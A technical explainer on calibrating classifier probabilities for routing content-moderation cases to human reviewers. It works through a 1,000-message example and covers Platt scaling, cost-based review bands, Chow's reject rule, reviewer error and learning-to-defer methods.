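# Calibrated classifier probabilities for sending hard cases to human reviewers, with Platt scaling, the Brier score and cross-entropy loss

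## What a calibrated probability is and why a review queue needs one

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. A binary classifier sorts them into two by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email is spam or whether a message breaks a site's rules. The texts for which the true answer is yes are the positives, and their share of all texts is the base rate. Most classifiers output a score, a number that tends to be higher for positives, rather than a yes or no. Whoever runs the classifier sets a threshold and counts texts that score at or above it as positive and the rest as negative. Some scores lie between 0 and 1 and so look like probabilities, but others can be any number. For example, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, outputs a text's distance from that boundary.

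With a single threshold, the classifier decides every message, including those on which it does little better than chance. An operator who has people available can instead set two thresholds. The software accepts messages that score below the lower threshold and rejects those that score above the upper one. A person reads and decides on the messages in between, which make up the review band. The review budget is the number of messages that people have time to read. OpenAI's free classifier for harmful content returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. *Moderation*, the company's developer guide to the classifier, suggests using these scores for human-review queues, among other things, and not as an automatic decision to block.

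If the software removes messages scored 0.95 without anyone reading them, the operator would like to know whether one in twenty of those messages is harmless or one in five.

### A thousand messages

Suppose a site uses a classifier to screen 1,000 messages for policy violations. The classifier gives each message one of three scores, which the site treats as the probability of a violation. Moderators then check every message to see whether it is a violation.

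| Group | Messages | Stated probability | Violations | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.05 | 24 | 3% |
| B | 120 | 0.50 | 48 | 40% |
| C | 80 | 0.95 | 64 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.176 on average | 136 | 13.6% |

The base rate is 13.6%. The stated probabilities are too high in every group and add up to 176 expected violations, 40 more than the moderators found.

Calibration is the property that this classifier lacks. Write Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 for a harmless message, and let p be the stated probability. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value of p that it gives,

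P(Y = 1 | p) = p.

Calibration means that among all the messages with the same stated probability, the share of violations equals that probability. *Probability calibration*, a manual page for the standard programming library scikit-learn, explains that about 80% of the cases given a value close to 0.8 should be positive. Group C would need 76 violations to meet this definition and has 64.

The definition applies to groups of cases, so no single message can confirm or refute it. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, illustrate this with an explanation that the British weather service used to give the public. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, but over many such days rain should fall on about 80% of them. The same survey reprints a table of rain forecasts from 1920, in which rain followed eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts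 between 40% and 49%. With 15 cases, chance alone moves the observed share by about 13 percentage points (one standard deviation), so the forecaster may have been perfectly calibrated. With the 120 messages of group B, the standard deviation is about 4.5 points, so a gap of ten points is harder to attribute to chance. Real classifiers produce thousands of different values and rarely repeat one, so checking calibration requires pooling neighbouring values. Flach, in *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, notes that larger pools give steadier frequencies but a less detailed picture.

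Pooling can also hide a fault. Many studies measure a classifier's confidence, which is the probability of the answer it rates more likely, so 0.05 and 0.95 both count as 95% confidence. If groups A and C are pooled this way, the classifier looks excellent, because the answer it rates more likely is right for 840 of 880 messages, or 95.5%. Yet its removals are wrong four times as often as stated, while its acceptances are wrong less often than stated. If group A had 28 violations instead of 24, confidence would match accuracy exactly across the two groups, but group C would be no better. A classifier can therefore meet the confidence definition of calibration without meeting the one in the formula, although Silva Filho and colleagues call the two equivalent when there are only two classes. A review queue with a separate threshold at each end needs the formula's stricter definition.

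A classifier's calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are violations, and is then used on the site above, where 13.6% are. If violations and harmless messages look the same as before and only their proportions differ, a message scored 0.50 now has a 13.6% chance of being a violation.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

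Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no answers that are right once the operator has set a threshold. Ranking is the classifier's ability to give violations higher scores than harmless messages. Calibration is separate from both, so a classifier can be good at any one of the three and bad at another.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless for a review queue. Suppose a classifier gives every message the base rate, 0.136. It is perfectly calibrated, since 13.6% of the messages given that probability are violations. With a threshold at 0.5, it accepts everything, so it is 86.4% accurate but finds no violations. It can't select messages for review, because either all 1,000 fall in the review band or none do. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a similar case in meteorology. Rain fell on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster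 with no skill at telling one occasion from another would do best to say 0.3 every time. Brier wrote that a good match between stated and observed frequencies is therefore not enough to show that forecasts are useful, and that one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

The site's classifier, by contrast, ranks the three groups in the right order, with violation rates of 3%, 40% and 80%, but its probabilities are wrong.

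Language models that moderate content show the same mismatches. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error, an average gap of 12.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but it was right on only 68% of the texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B had a larger gap, 16.8 points, and was right on 83%. Hu then calculated each model's error rate if people reviewed the half of the texts on which it was least confident. On the remaining half, the error rate was 8.4% for Gemma and 24.7% for OLMo. Despite its smaller calibration error, OLMo was much worse for choosing which texts to send to reviewers, because its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones poorly.

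A classifier can also be good at separating the classes but have unreliable confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces. The paper also counts the errors that a model makes with more than 90% confidence. These errors are the most worrying for a review queue, because a queue that selects uncertain cases will normally leave them out. The site has 40 such errors, made up of the 24 violations in group A and the 16 harmless messages in group C.

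### Why the right order is not enough

For some review queues, ranking matters more than calibration. If moderators start with the highest score and read down until their time runs out, only the order counts, so a correction that keeps the order doesn't change which messages they read. The usual corrections do keep it. Platt scaling, covered later, uses an S-shaped curve that is strictly increasing when fitted to a sensible score, so a message that scored higher than another before the correction still does afterwards, according to scikit-learn.

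A queue for uncertain cases takes the messages with probabilities nearest to a threshold, not those at the top of the ranking. Correcting the probabilities can change which messages are nearest, even when it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Say the site has one threshold at 0.5 and people to read 200 messages, the 200 closest to it. Group B goes first and fills 120 places. On the stated probabilities, groups A and C are tied for the other 80, both 0.45 away from the threshold. If the site fills the places at random from the 880 messages in the two groups, the moderators will catch between three and four of the 40 errors there. Now replace the stated probabilities with the observed shares. Group A moves to 0.03, group B to 0.40 and group C to 0.80. The order is what it was, but C is now 0.30 from the threshold and A is 0.47 away, so all 80 places go to group C, and the moderators rescue 16 harmless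 messages that the software would have removed. (Whether a rescued message is worth as much as a violation caught is a question about the cost of errors, which comes with the choice of thresholds.)

The effect is easier to see with a fixed review band. If people read every message with a probability between 0.10 and 0.90, they review the 120 messages in group B under the stated probabilities, but the 200 messages in groups B and C under the corrected ones. An operator who had planned staffing for 120 messages would not have enough reviewers for the other 80.

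The site also cannot estimate from a ranking alone how many mistakes it is making on messages nobody reviews. The stated probabilities imply 40 violations among the accepted messages in group A, but there are actually 24. They also imply 4 harmless messages among the removals in group C, where there are actually 16.

Temperature scaling is an important exception because it is such a common correction for language models. It divides the logit of each probability, ln(p/(1−p)), by a single constant. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of zero, so it stays the same. A constant above 1 moves other probabilities towards 0.5 but never changes which of two is closer to it. Hu found that temperature scaling cut the calibration error of the six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of confidence. A queue of fixed size, filled by closeness to 0.5, would therefore contain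 the same texts before and after. Temperature scaling also could not have broken the tie between groups A and C, because it moves 0.05 and 0.95 by equal amounts.

The exception holds only when the threshold is 0.5. A site that minded missed violations more than wrong removals might set the threshold at 0.20, and a message at 0.30 would then be closer to it than a message at 0.02. Dividing the logits by 3, which is within the range of 2.7 to 9.0 that Hu's models needed, moves the two messages to 0.43 and 0.21, so the second is now closer. A reviewer with time for only one of them would read the second instead of the first.

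### From rain forecasts to language models

Checking stated probabilities against frequencies began in weather forecasting. Brier, at the United States Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, yet followed only half of the forecasts of 0.80 or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale, which calibration methods now do by computation. The review queue has a separate origin in pattern recognition. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the best rule for when a system should decline to classify a case, and related the error rate to the refusal rate. In that literature "reject" means to withhold a decision; Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe it as a third decision that expresses doubt, useful for a tumour that an expert should examine. Chow's rule uses probabilities,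 and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it stops giving the best trade-off when they contain errors. Platt (1999) addressed classifiers that don't produce probabilities, by training a support vector machine and then fitting a curve that converts its outputs into probabilities. With a language model, the operator can ask whether a text breaks the policy and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers, without fitting a curve. Hu obtained the main confidence figures this way and found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident.

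OpenAI's earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that its moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* announced scores designed to represent the probability of a violation, so that a threshold chosen for one model should work much the same for its successors. Thresholds chosen for the old model, however, might not carry over to the new one. A developer who replied to the announcement posted scores from both the old default and the new model. Harassment had risen from 0.46 to 0.89, so a threshold of 0.5 would have given opposite answers, and graphic violence had fallen from 0.46 to 0.18.

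OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports areas under the precision-recall curve ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but these figures do not show whether the new scores are calibrated. They measure only how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones, so they would be the same whether 95% or 80% of texts scoring 0.95 were harmful. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration over time. An operator who wants to know what 0.95 means on a particular site has to label some of that site's messages and count how many of those scoring near 0.95 are harmful.

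## Deciding which cases a person should see

The site can do three things with a message: accept it, remove it, or pay a moderator to read it. The cheapest choice depends on p, the probability that the message is a violation, and on three prices. Let m be the cost of a miss (a violation that stays up), f the cost of a false alarm (a harmless message that the software removes) and r the cost of one review, all in the same unit. If correct decisions cost nothing and moderators never err, the expected costs are:

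- accept automatically: p × m
- remove automatically: (1 − p) × f
- review: r

Review is cheaper than acceptance when pm is greater than r, and cheaper than removal when (1 − p)f is greater than r. Both conditions hold when

r/m < p < 1 − r/f,

which is the review band. A higher price for misses lowers the bottom of the band and leaves the top where it was. A higher price for false alarms raises only the top.

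Suppose the site assigns a loss of 50 to a miss, 20 to a false alarm and 2 to a review. It should then send a message to a moderator when the probability of a violation is between 2/50 = 0.04 and 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. A message with a 5% chance of being a violation is reviewed, while one with a 95% chance is treated as a violation without review.

### Where a review is worth most

Without moderators, the site would compare only the first two costs. They are equal when p = f/(m + f), which for this site is 20/70, or 0.286. The software should remove messages with a higher p and accept those with a lower one. Elkan (2001) derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* from a table that gives a cost to each combination of decision and truth.

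A review also saves the most when p is 0.286. Accepting is the best automatic decision below that point, and its expected cost rises by 0.50 with each percentage point of p. Above that point it is better to remove, and the expected cost falls by 0.20 per point. An automatic decision at 0.286 costs 14.29 on average, so a review saves 12.29, compared with 8 when p is 0.5.

Because the two slopes differ, distance from the threshold is a poor guide to what moderators should read first. A message at 0.10 is closer to the threshold of 0.286 than a message at 0.60, but leaving it to the software results in an average loss of 5, compared with 8 for the message at 0.60.

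The peak is also the most that a review can be worth. If r is at least mf/(m + f), which is 14.29 here, the lower threshold meets or passes the upper one, so the band is empty and the software should decide every case.

Chow's rule is the special case in which both errors cost the same. If c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, the band becomes c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c. It is centred on 0.5 and shrinks to that point when a review costs half as much as an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this form of the rule for two classes and notes that it doesn't need exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, cases at 0.88 and 0.96 get the same automatic decision, so confusing the two doesn't change the outcome.

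Some operators don't let software remove messages, so it can only accept a message or send it to review, and only the lower threshold remains. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this rule, known as the cost-loss model, to a system that either releases an answer or sends it to a person. An answer with a 30% chance of being faulty goes to review if a review costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not if it costs 40%.

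### What the wrong probabilities cost the site

In the site's thousand messages, group A has a stated probability of 0.05, just inside the band, but its observed share of violations is 0.03, just outside it. Group C has a stated probability of 0.95, above the band, but its observed share is 0.80, inside it. Group B is inside the band on both figures. The table compares four policies: reviewing the groups whose stated probability is in the band, reviewing those whose observed share is in the band, reviewing everything, and reviewing nothing.

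| Policy | Messages reviewed | Violations left up | Harmless messages removed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band on stated probabilities | 920 | 0 | 16 | 2,160 |
| Band on observed shares | 200 | 24 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Review nothing, threshold at 0.286 | 0 | 24 | 88 | 2,960 |

If the site uses the stated probabilities, it spends 1,840 on reviews, most of them in group A, and removes 16 harmless messages from the group it didn't read. It would do better to ignore its classifier and read every message. If it uses the observed shares, it spends 400 on reviews and loses 1,200 to misses.

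The cheaper policy lets 24 violations through, and the more expensive one lets none through. It is cheaper only because of the costs assigned to reviews and misses. Moderators would have to read about 33 messages in group A to find one violation, at a cost of 67, and the site has set the cost of a miss at 50. If the site raised that to 70, the band would start below 0.03 and the moderators would read group A too. An operator who finds 24 missed violations unacceptable has set the cost of a miss too low, and should raise it rather than go back to the wrong probabilities. With a classifier that scores several kinds of harm separately, as OpenAI's does, the operator can set a different cost for each.

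The two policies differ by 560, of which 400 comes from group A and 160 from group C. Group B contributes nothing, although its stated probability is ten points too high, because 0.50 and 0.40 lead to the same action. For a review queue, an error in a probability matters when it moves a case across a threshold. Some measures of miscalibration would miss this. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* proposes one that weights overstated and understated probabilities differently, with a penalty proportional to the size of the gap and the number of cases. All three groups here have overstated probabilities, so B and C would receive the same penalty (120 messages at ten points, 80 messages at fifteen).

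Small errors near a threshold can therefore have large consequences. The share in group A is estimated from 24 violations in 800 messages, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. With 33 violations, the group would have been inside the band.

### Setting the prices

The formula depends only on the ratios r/m and r/f, so the site doesn't need to assign a monetary value to a missed violation. It can instead decide how many messages a moderator should be willing to read to find one violation (25 with these values) or to save one harmless message (10).

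The costs of all outcomes must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan shows how easy this is to get wrong, using a well-known dataset of German loan applicants that comes with a table of costs. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same cost. The table counts the profit lost by refusing a good applicant but leaves out the profit earned by accepting one. A site would make the same mistake if it counted lost advertising revenue as a cost of wrongly removing a message but gave no credit for the advertising revenue from messages it rightly leaves up.

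The probabilities must also match the site's own mix of messages. If the site differs from the calibration data only in its base rate, Elkan's conversion corrects the probabilities by multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For a classifier calibrated on an even mix, the site's thresholds of 0.04 and 0.90 correspond to 0.21 and 0.98 on the classifier's own scale. Elkan recommends this explicit calculation over rebalancing the training set to move the threshold, because rebalancing has little effect on classifiers produced by standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods.

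When the probabilities are wrong and nobody has corrected them, an operator can still tune the thresholds directly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class to reduce the effect of errors in the probabilities, even where Chow's rule would use the same value of c for every class. The tuned thresholds make up for some of the error, but they are no longer calculated from the prices, so the operator has to tune them again whenever a price changes.

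### Reviewers who make mistakes

Moderators are sometimes wrong, and a wrong review costs as much as a wrong automatic decision, plus the price of the review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, build this into the rule. If moderators err at a rate e regardless of whether the message is a violation, the expected cost of a review becomes

r + e[pm + (1 − p)f],

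and the band becomes

(r + ef) / ((1 − e)m + ef) < p < ((1 − e)f − r) / ((1 − e)f + em).

With e = 0.05, an assumed figure that a site would have to measure, the band shrinks from 0.04–0.90 to about 0.06–0.79. Group C, at 0.80, is now just outside it. Reviewing those 80 messages would cost 336 in expectation, while removing them all would cost 320. The moderators would make only 4 mistakes, compared with 16 for the software, but about three of the four would be violations left up, which cost 50 each.

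The smaller band also removes the extra cost of miscalibration. The classifier is as overconfident as before, but at these thresholds the site accepts group A, reviews group B and removes group C whether it uses the stated probabilities or the observed shares. The cost is 1,952 either way.

If both errors cost the same, the rule simplifies to adding the reviewer's error rate, e, to c at each end of the band. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives this version for fields that software reads from financial documents. A field should go to a person when its probability of being correct is below 1 − e − c. If that number is zero or less, no field should go to a person. In the site's case, where the two errors have different costs, moderators would have to be wrong 43% of the time before no case was worth sending to them.

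For an operator who cares only about accuracy, review helps only if reviewers are right more often than the classifier on the cases they receive. Yu and colleagues checked this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They counted one missed warm day as heavily as 100 reviews, so their policy sent many days for review even though the model was right on 93% of them. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

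### A fixed number of reviews

Many operators have a review team that can read a fixed number of messages, say 200 a day, and must choose which ones to send. (Some set the budget as a share of the messages that the software has flagged, not of all messages.) The price of a review then doesn't affect the choice, and the best policy is to rank messages by the expected loss from leaving them to the software, min(pm, (1 − p)f), and review them from the top down. If reviewers make mistakes, Yu and colleagues rank messages by how much a review would save after allowing for those mistakes, and stop early if another review would save nothing.

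If moderators make no mistakes and the observed shares hold, the average loss from leaving a message unread is 12 in group B, 4 in group C and 1.50 in group A. The first 120 reviews therefore go to B, the next 80 to C and the rest to A. Group C comes before A even though rescuing a harmless message is worth 20 and catching a violation is worth 50, because 80 reviews in C rescue 16 harmless messages, worth 320, while 80 in A catch between two and three violations, worth about 120.

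The same figures can convert a review budget into a price per review, or the reverse. A team that can review 120 messages reads the same ones the band would select if a review cost between 4 and 12. For a team that can review 200, the matching price is between 1.50 and 4. Chow found the general form of this relation in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve that plots errors against withheld decisions equals the threshold at that point. An operator can use the slope to decide whether to hire. If the last message that moderators have time for would have cost 4 if left unread, another review is worth paying up to 4 for. The average over all 200 reviews is 8.80, so using it instead would greatly overstate the value of the next hire.

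In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) use a lower and an upper threshold, as the site does, and look for the pair that performs best without sending people more cases than a fixed budget allows. If the goal is accuracy, every error counts the same and the value of a review is min(p, 1 − p). This peaks at 0.5, so the best policy reviews the cases closest to 0.5, whatever the distribution of scores. Prices can reverse that order: for accuracy, reviewing a message at 0.80 is worth more than reviewing one at 0.10 (0.20 against 0.10), but at the site's prices it is worth less (4 against 5).

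#### When the goal is F1

Many teams judge a classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of removals that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that the software removes). In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated probabilities the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. Their proof considers a small group of cases, each with probability s of being positive. Calling these cases positive raises F1 if s/(1 − s) is at least TP/(TP + FP + FN), which rearranges to s ≥ F1/2. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5.

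With the site's observed shares, removing group C alone gives an F1 of 0.59, removing B and C gives 0.67, and removing everything gives 0.24. The best F1 is 0.67, so the threshold is half that, 0.33. Group B, at 0.40, is above the threshold, so removing it raises F1. An operator aiming for accuracy would accept group B.

Elkan's formula also gives a threshold of 0.33 when a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. A team that optimises F1 is therefore using a price ratio it didn't choose, and the ratio changes with the data. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the F1-optimal rule labels a case with probability 0.1 positive if that is the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other case is at 0.5, the threshold is about 1/3, so the rule labels the same case negative. They also prove that if a classifier gives every case the same probability, labelling them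 all positive maximises F1. If a site's classifier gave all 1,000 messages the base rate of 0.136, maximising F1 would therefore mean removing every message. The cost-based band has neither problem, because a message's treatment depends only on its own probability and the prices.

#### Muric and Minton's simulations

To test how much human review helps, Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time, drawing the probabilities from a distribution with two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. The peaks were equal in one version, while the second put most cases near 1 and the third put most near 0. They tried 30 values of each threshold, the lower from 0.01 to 0.50 and the upper from 0.50 to 0.99, and ran each of the 900 pairs 100 times. With equal peaks and human review limited to 20% of cases, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93. Under the same assumptions, the software alone would reach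 about 0.88. Further reviews helped less and less in all three versions. Precision rose steeply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall rose more gradually.

The version with most cases near 0 needed far more review to reach the same F1. The likely reason is that F1 does not count correctly labelled negatives, so the same number of errors lowers it more when positives are rare. Muric and Minton attribute the difference to less confident predictions, but the two lopsided versions are mirror images, so their predictions are equally far from 0.5. A moderation queue, where most messages are harmless, resembles the version with most cases near 0.

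Their formal objective also needs correcting. They maximise the expected number of true positives, counting every positive above the lower threshold, whether a person or the software decides it. That sum doesn't depend on the upper threshold, so software that called everything positive would get a perfect score without any human review. The total number of correct decisions, which they mention as an alternative, would work as an objective, and so would F1, which they use for their main results.

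Muric and Minton also ran the procedure on their company's system for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. They had no correct answers for those pairs, so they calculated the F1 from the system's own probabilities, assuming these were calibrated. If the system were overconfident, the estimate would be too high. The test therefore shows that the method runs on real scores, but it is only weak evidence of the system's accuracy.

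The simulations all assume calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers. Muric and Minton expect the overall shape of the trade-off to stay the same under mild miscalibration, and advise operators to check calibration before setting thresholds. They may well be right about the shape, but mild miscalibration could still change the reviewers' workload. In the site's example, an error of two percentage points (0.05 instead of 0.03) sent 800 extra messages to the moderators.

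### Training the rule on reviewers' own errors

The band with reviewer error uses a single error rate for all messages. Moderators are probably better at some kinds of message than others, and a text that is hard for the software may be hard for them too. Learning-to-defer methods train the routing rule on records of reviewers' decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the approach with the example of a system that screens for melanoma. The system is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the system should decide them itself.

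Earlier methods apply a fixed penalty to each case that the software passes to a reviewer. Madras and colleagues replace this penalty with the reviewer's own loss on that case. They prove that if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, the two approaches have the same objective, so using the reviewer's record has no benefit.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the idea into a standard training procedure. When accuracy is the goal, the best rule sends a case to the reviewer if the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Their method treats "defer" as an extra class and trains a single network on examples labelled with both the true class and the reviewer's decision. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a small classifier concentrate on the cases that the reviewer gets wrong.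 In a test with 2,000 training images, ten classes of object and a simulated reviewer, the combined system was right 70% of the time. A simpler method trains one network for the task and another to predict the reviewer, then follows whichever is more confident. It was right 62% of the time.

The advantage of joint training nearly disappeared on text. Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and simulated a reviewer who was less reliable on tweets in African-American English. Joint training reached 92.9% and the simpler method 92.4%, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in the figures. Even a rule given the reviewer's exact error rates reached only 93.2%. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. Using the simpler method to add a reviewer who was equally accurate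 on both groups widened that difference to 45 points.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses the same rule but estimates the reviewer's current chance of being right from recent decisions. On the same tweets, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose or fell over each run of ten tweets, this method was 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. Such a system gets data on a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when the reviewer has recovered.

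All of these methods need cases for which the operator knows both the reviewer's answer and the correct one, which is hard to get because someone more reliable than the reviewer has to supply it. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) compared learned routing with a rule that needs no training. The rule lists the plausible labels for an image and, if there is more than one, picks the reviewer with the best record on those labels. It used 840 to 1,500 labels per reviewer, while the learned methods had 8,000 to 50,000 available. When labels were scarce, it needed as little as 8.7% of the number that the learned methods needed to beat it. The rule is appealing largely because it matches specialists to cases, but with only two possible answers it sends every uncertain message to the most accurate moderator.

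The extra data is worth collecting only if reviewers' error rates vary and the text predicts how. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies the same problem with a second model in place of the reviewer. If the second model's error rate is constant, or varies in ways the input doesn't predict, a learned rule improves little on the first model's confidence. The variation also has to be large enough to change a decision. In group B, review is worthwhile until moderators are wrong 31% of the time, so they should still see the kinds of message they misjudge 15% of the time. In group C the break-even error rate is 4.5%, so modest differences between kinds of message would matter.

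A site can get much of the benefit with less data by measuring moderators' error rate separately for a few broad kinds of message, such as those in each language, and putting each rate into the formula for the band. Estimating an error rate near 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 checked decisions for each kind. A trained routing rule makes sense if the operator already has thousands of checked decisions and good reason to think moderators' mistakes follow patterns too fine for these categories to capture.

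Yu and colleagues' river study suggests that a learned rule can do worse than Chow's rule when there is little data to train it. Chow's rule, applied to the model's confidence, cost 0.42 per day, where one review costs 1. Two versions of learning to defer, trained on 707 simulated reviewer decisions with the underlying model held fixed, cost 1.05 and 1.31, more than the 0.60 for using no reviewers. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate estimator of the model's errors from six kinds of signal, including confidence and disagreement between models. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, but it cost more than Chow's rule, at 0.57. Across 12 other models, the estimator beat uncorrected confidence on six. A version that used only the model's confidence and its answer, corrected by Platt scaling on the same data, also beat uncorrected confidence on six. The average difference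 in cost between this version and the estimator was too small to distinguish from zero.

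## Fitting Platt scaling with cross-validation

Counting the violations at each score works for a classifier with three scores, but not for one with thousands. Platt scaling replaces the counts with a smooth curve that turns any score f into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)).

The operator estimates the two numbers A and B from labelled messages. A is negative if higher scores mean more violations, and the larger it is in size, the steeper the curve. B moves the curve left or right. Taking the logit of both sides gives a straight line:

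ln(p/(1 − p)) = −Af − B.

Platt scaling assumes that each extra point of score raises the log-odds of a violation by the same amount. It is a logistic regression with the score as its only input, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out.

### Why a logistic curve

Platt developed the method for support vector machines. Training tries to push positives to a score of +1 or more and negatives to −1 or less, and the strip between those two values is the margin. Platt's chapter, *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, looks at how the scores of each class spread out and finds that near the margin the two densities look exponential. Suppose that among violations the density grows in proportion to exp(af) as the score rises, and that among harmless messages it shrinks in proportion to exp(−bf). By Bayes' rule, the odds of a violation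 at score f are the base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of the two densities, so

ln(p/(1 − p)) = constant + (a + b)f.

This is the straight line above, with A = −(a + b). The base rate is part of the constant, and so of B.

Earlier methods fitted a normal distribution to the scores of each class. If the two distributions have the same variance, the log-odds are again linear in the score and the result is the same curve. If the variances differ, the log-odds include an f² term, so beyond some point a higher score means a lower probability. Platt objected to this reversal and also found that the scores often weren't normally distributed. Equal variance is an especially doubtful assumption for a moderation queue because, according to scikit-learn's documentation, it tends to fail when one class is much rarer than the other.

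Platt tested the method on three datasets against a similar classifier that learns probabilities directly during training. Neither gave better probabilities overall. The support vector machine had the advantage of needing only some of its training cases to score a new one. Adding the curve also often improved its yes-or-no decisions, which can happen because the curve doesn't have to cross 0.5 at a score of zero, the machine's usual cutoff between yes and no.

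In *A Simple Method For Estimating Conditional Probabilities For SVMs*, Rüping independently compared ways of converting SVM scores into probabilities on 11 datasets, and Platt scaling was among the best. With a linear boundary, its mean squared error was 0.091, against 0.100 for a classifier that models probabilities directly. With a more flexible boundary, Platt scaling did slightly worse than the direct classifier, at 0.077 against 0.075. A very crude method, which rescales scores linearly inside the margin and assigns a single probability to all cases beyond each edge, came close, with errors of 0.093 for the linear boundary and 0.090 for the flexible one.

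The method also works on classifiers built from language models. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small linear classifier to predict from a language model's internal state whether its answer to a question was right. The classifier separated right answers from wrong ones well but understated the chance that an answer was right, partly because its training gave less weight to right answers. Platt scaling reduced the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency from 0.22 to 0.006.

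### Fitting the thousand messages

The site's classifier already outputs numbers between 0 and 1, so the site uses their logits as f: −2.94 for group A, 0 for group B and 2.94 for group C. It then looks for the A and B that make the moderators' 1,000 labels most probable. With t = 1 for a violation and t = 0 for a harmless message, this means minimising

F(A, B) = −Σ [t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)],

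where the sum runs over all the messages. The minimum is at A = −0.865 and B = 0.745.

| Group | Stated probability | Probability after Platt scaling | Observed share | Expected violations | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 28.7 | 24 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.322 | 0.400 | 38.6 | 48 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 68.7 | 64 |

If the stated probabilities had already been calibrated, the fit would have returned A = −1 and B = 0, which leave them unchanged. The fitted A shrinks every logit by 13.5%, towards even odds. The fitted B then multiplies the odds by exp(−0.745), or 0.47. Together they turn a stated probability of 0.70 that a message is a violation into a calibrated probability of 0.50.

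The new probabilities are closer to the observed shares in all three groups, but none matches exactly. At the minimum, F has zero slope in both directions, so the curve must meet two conditions. The expected violations must add up to the actual 136, and the sum of p × f over all messages must equal the sum of t × f. Because group B has f = 0 and the other two groups are equally far from zero, the second condition means that the difference in expected violations between C and A must be 40, as in the data. Any curve that meets both conditions and overestimates A must overestimate C by the same number and underestimate B by twice as many. This curve overestimates A and C by 4.7 violations each and underestimates B by 9.4. If the logistic shape were right, chance would produce a misfit this large in only 1% to 2% of samples, so the shape is probably somewhat wrong for this classifier.

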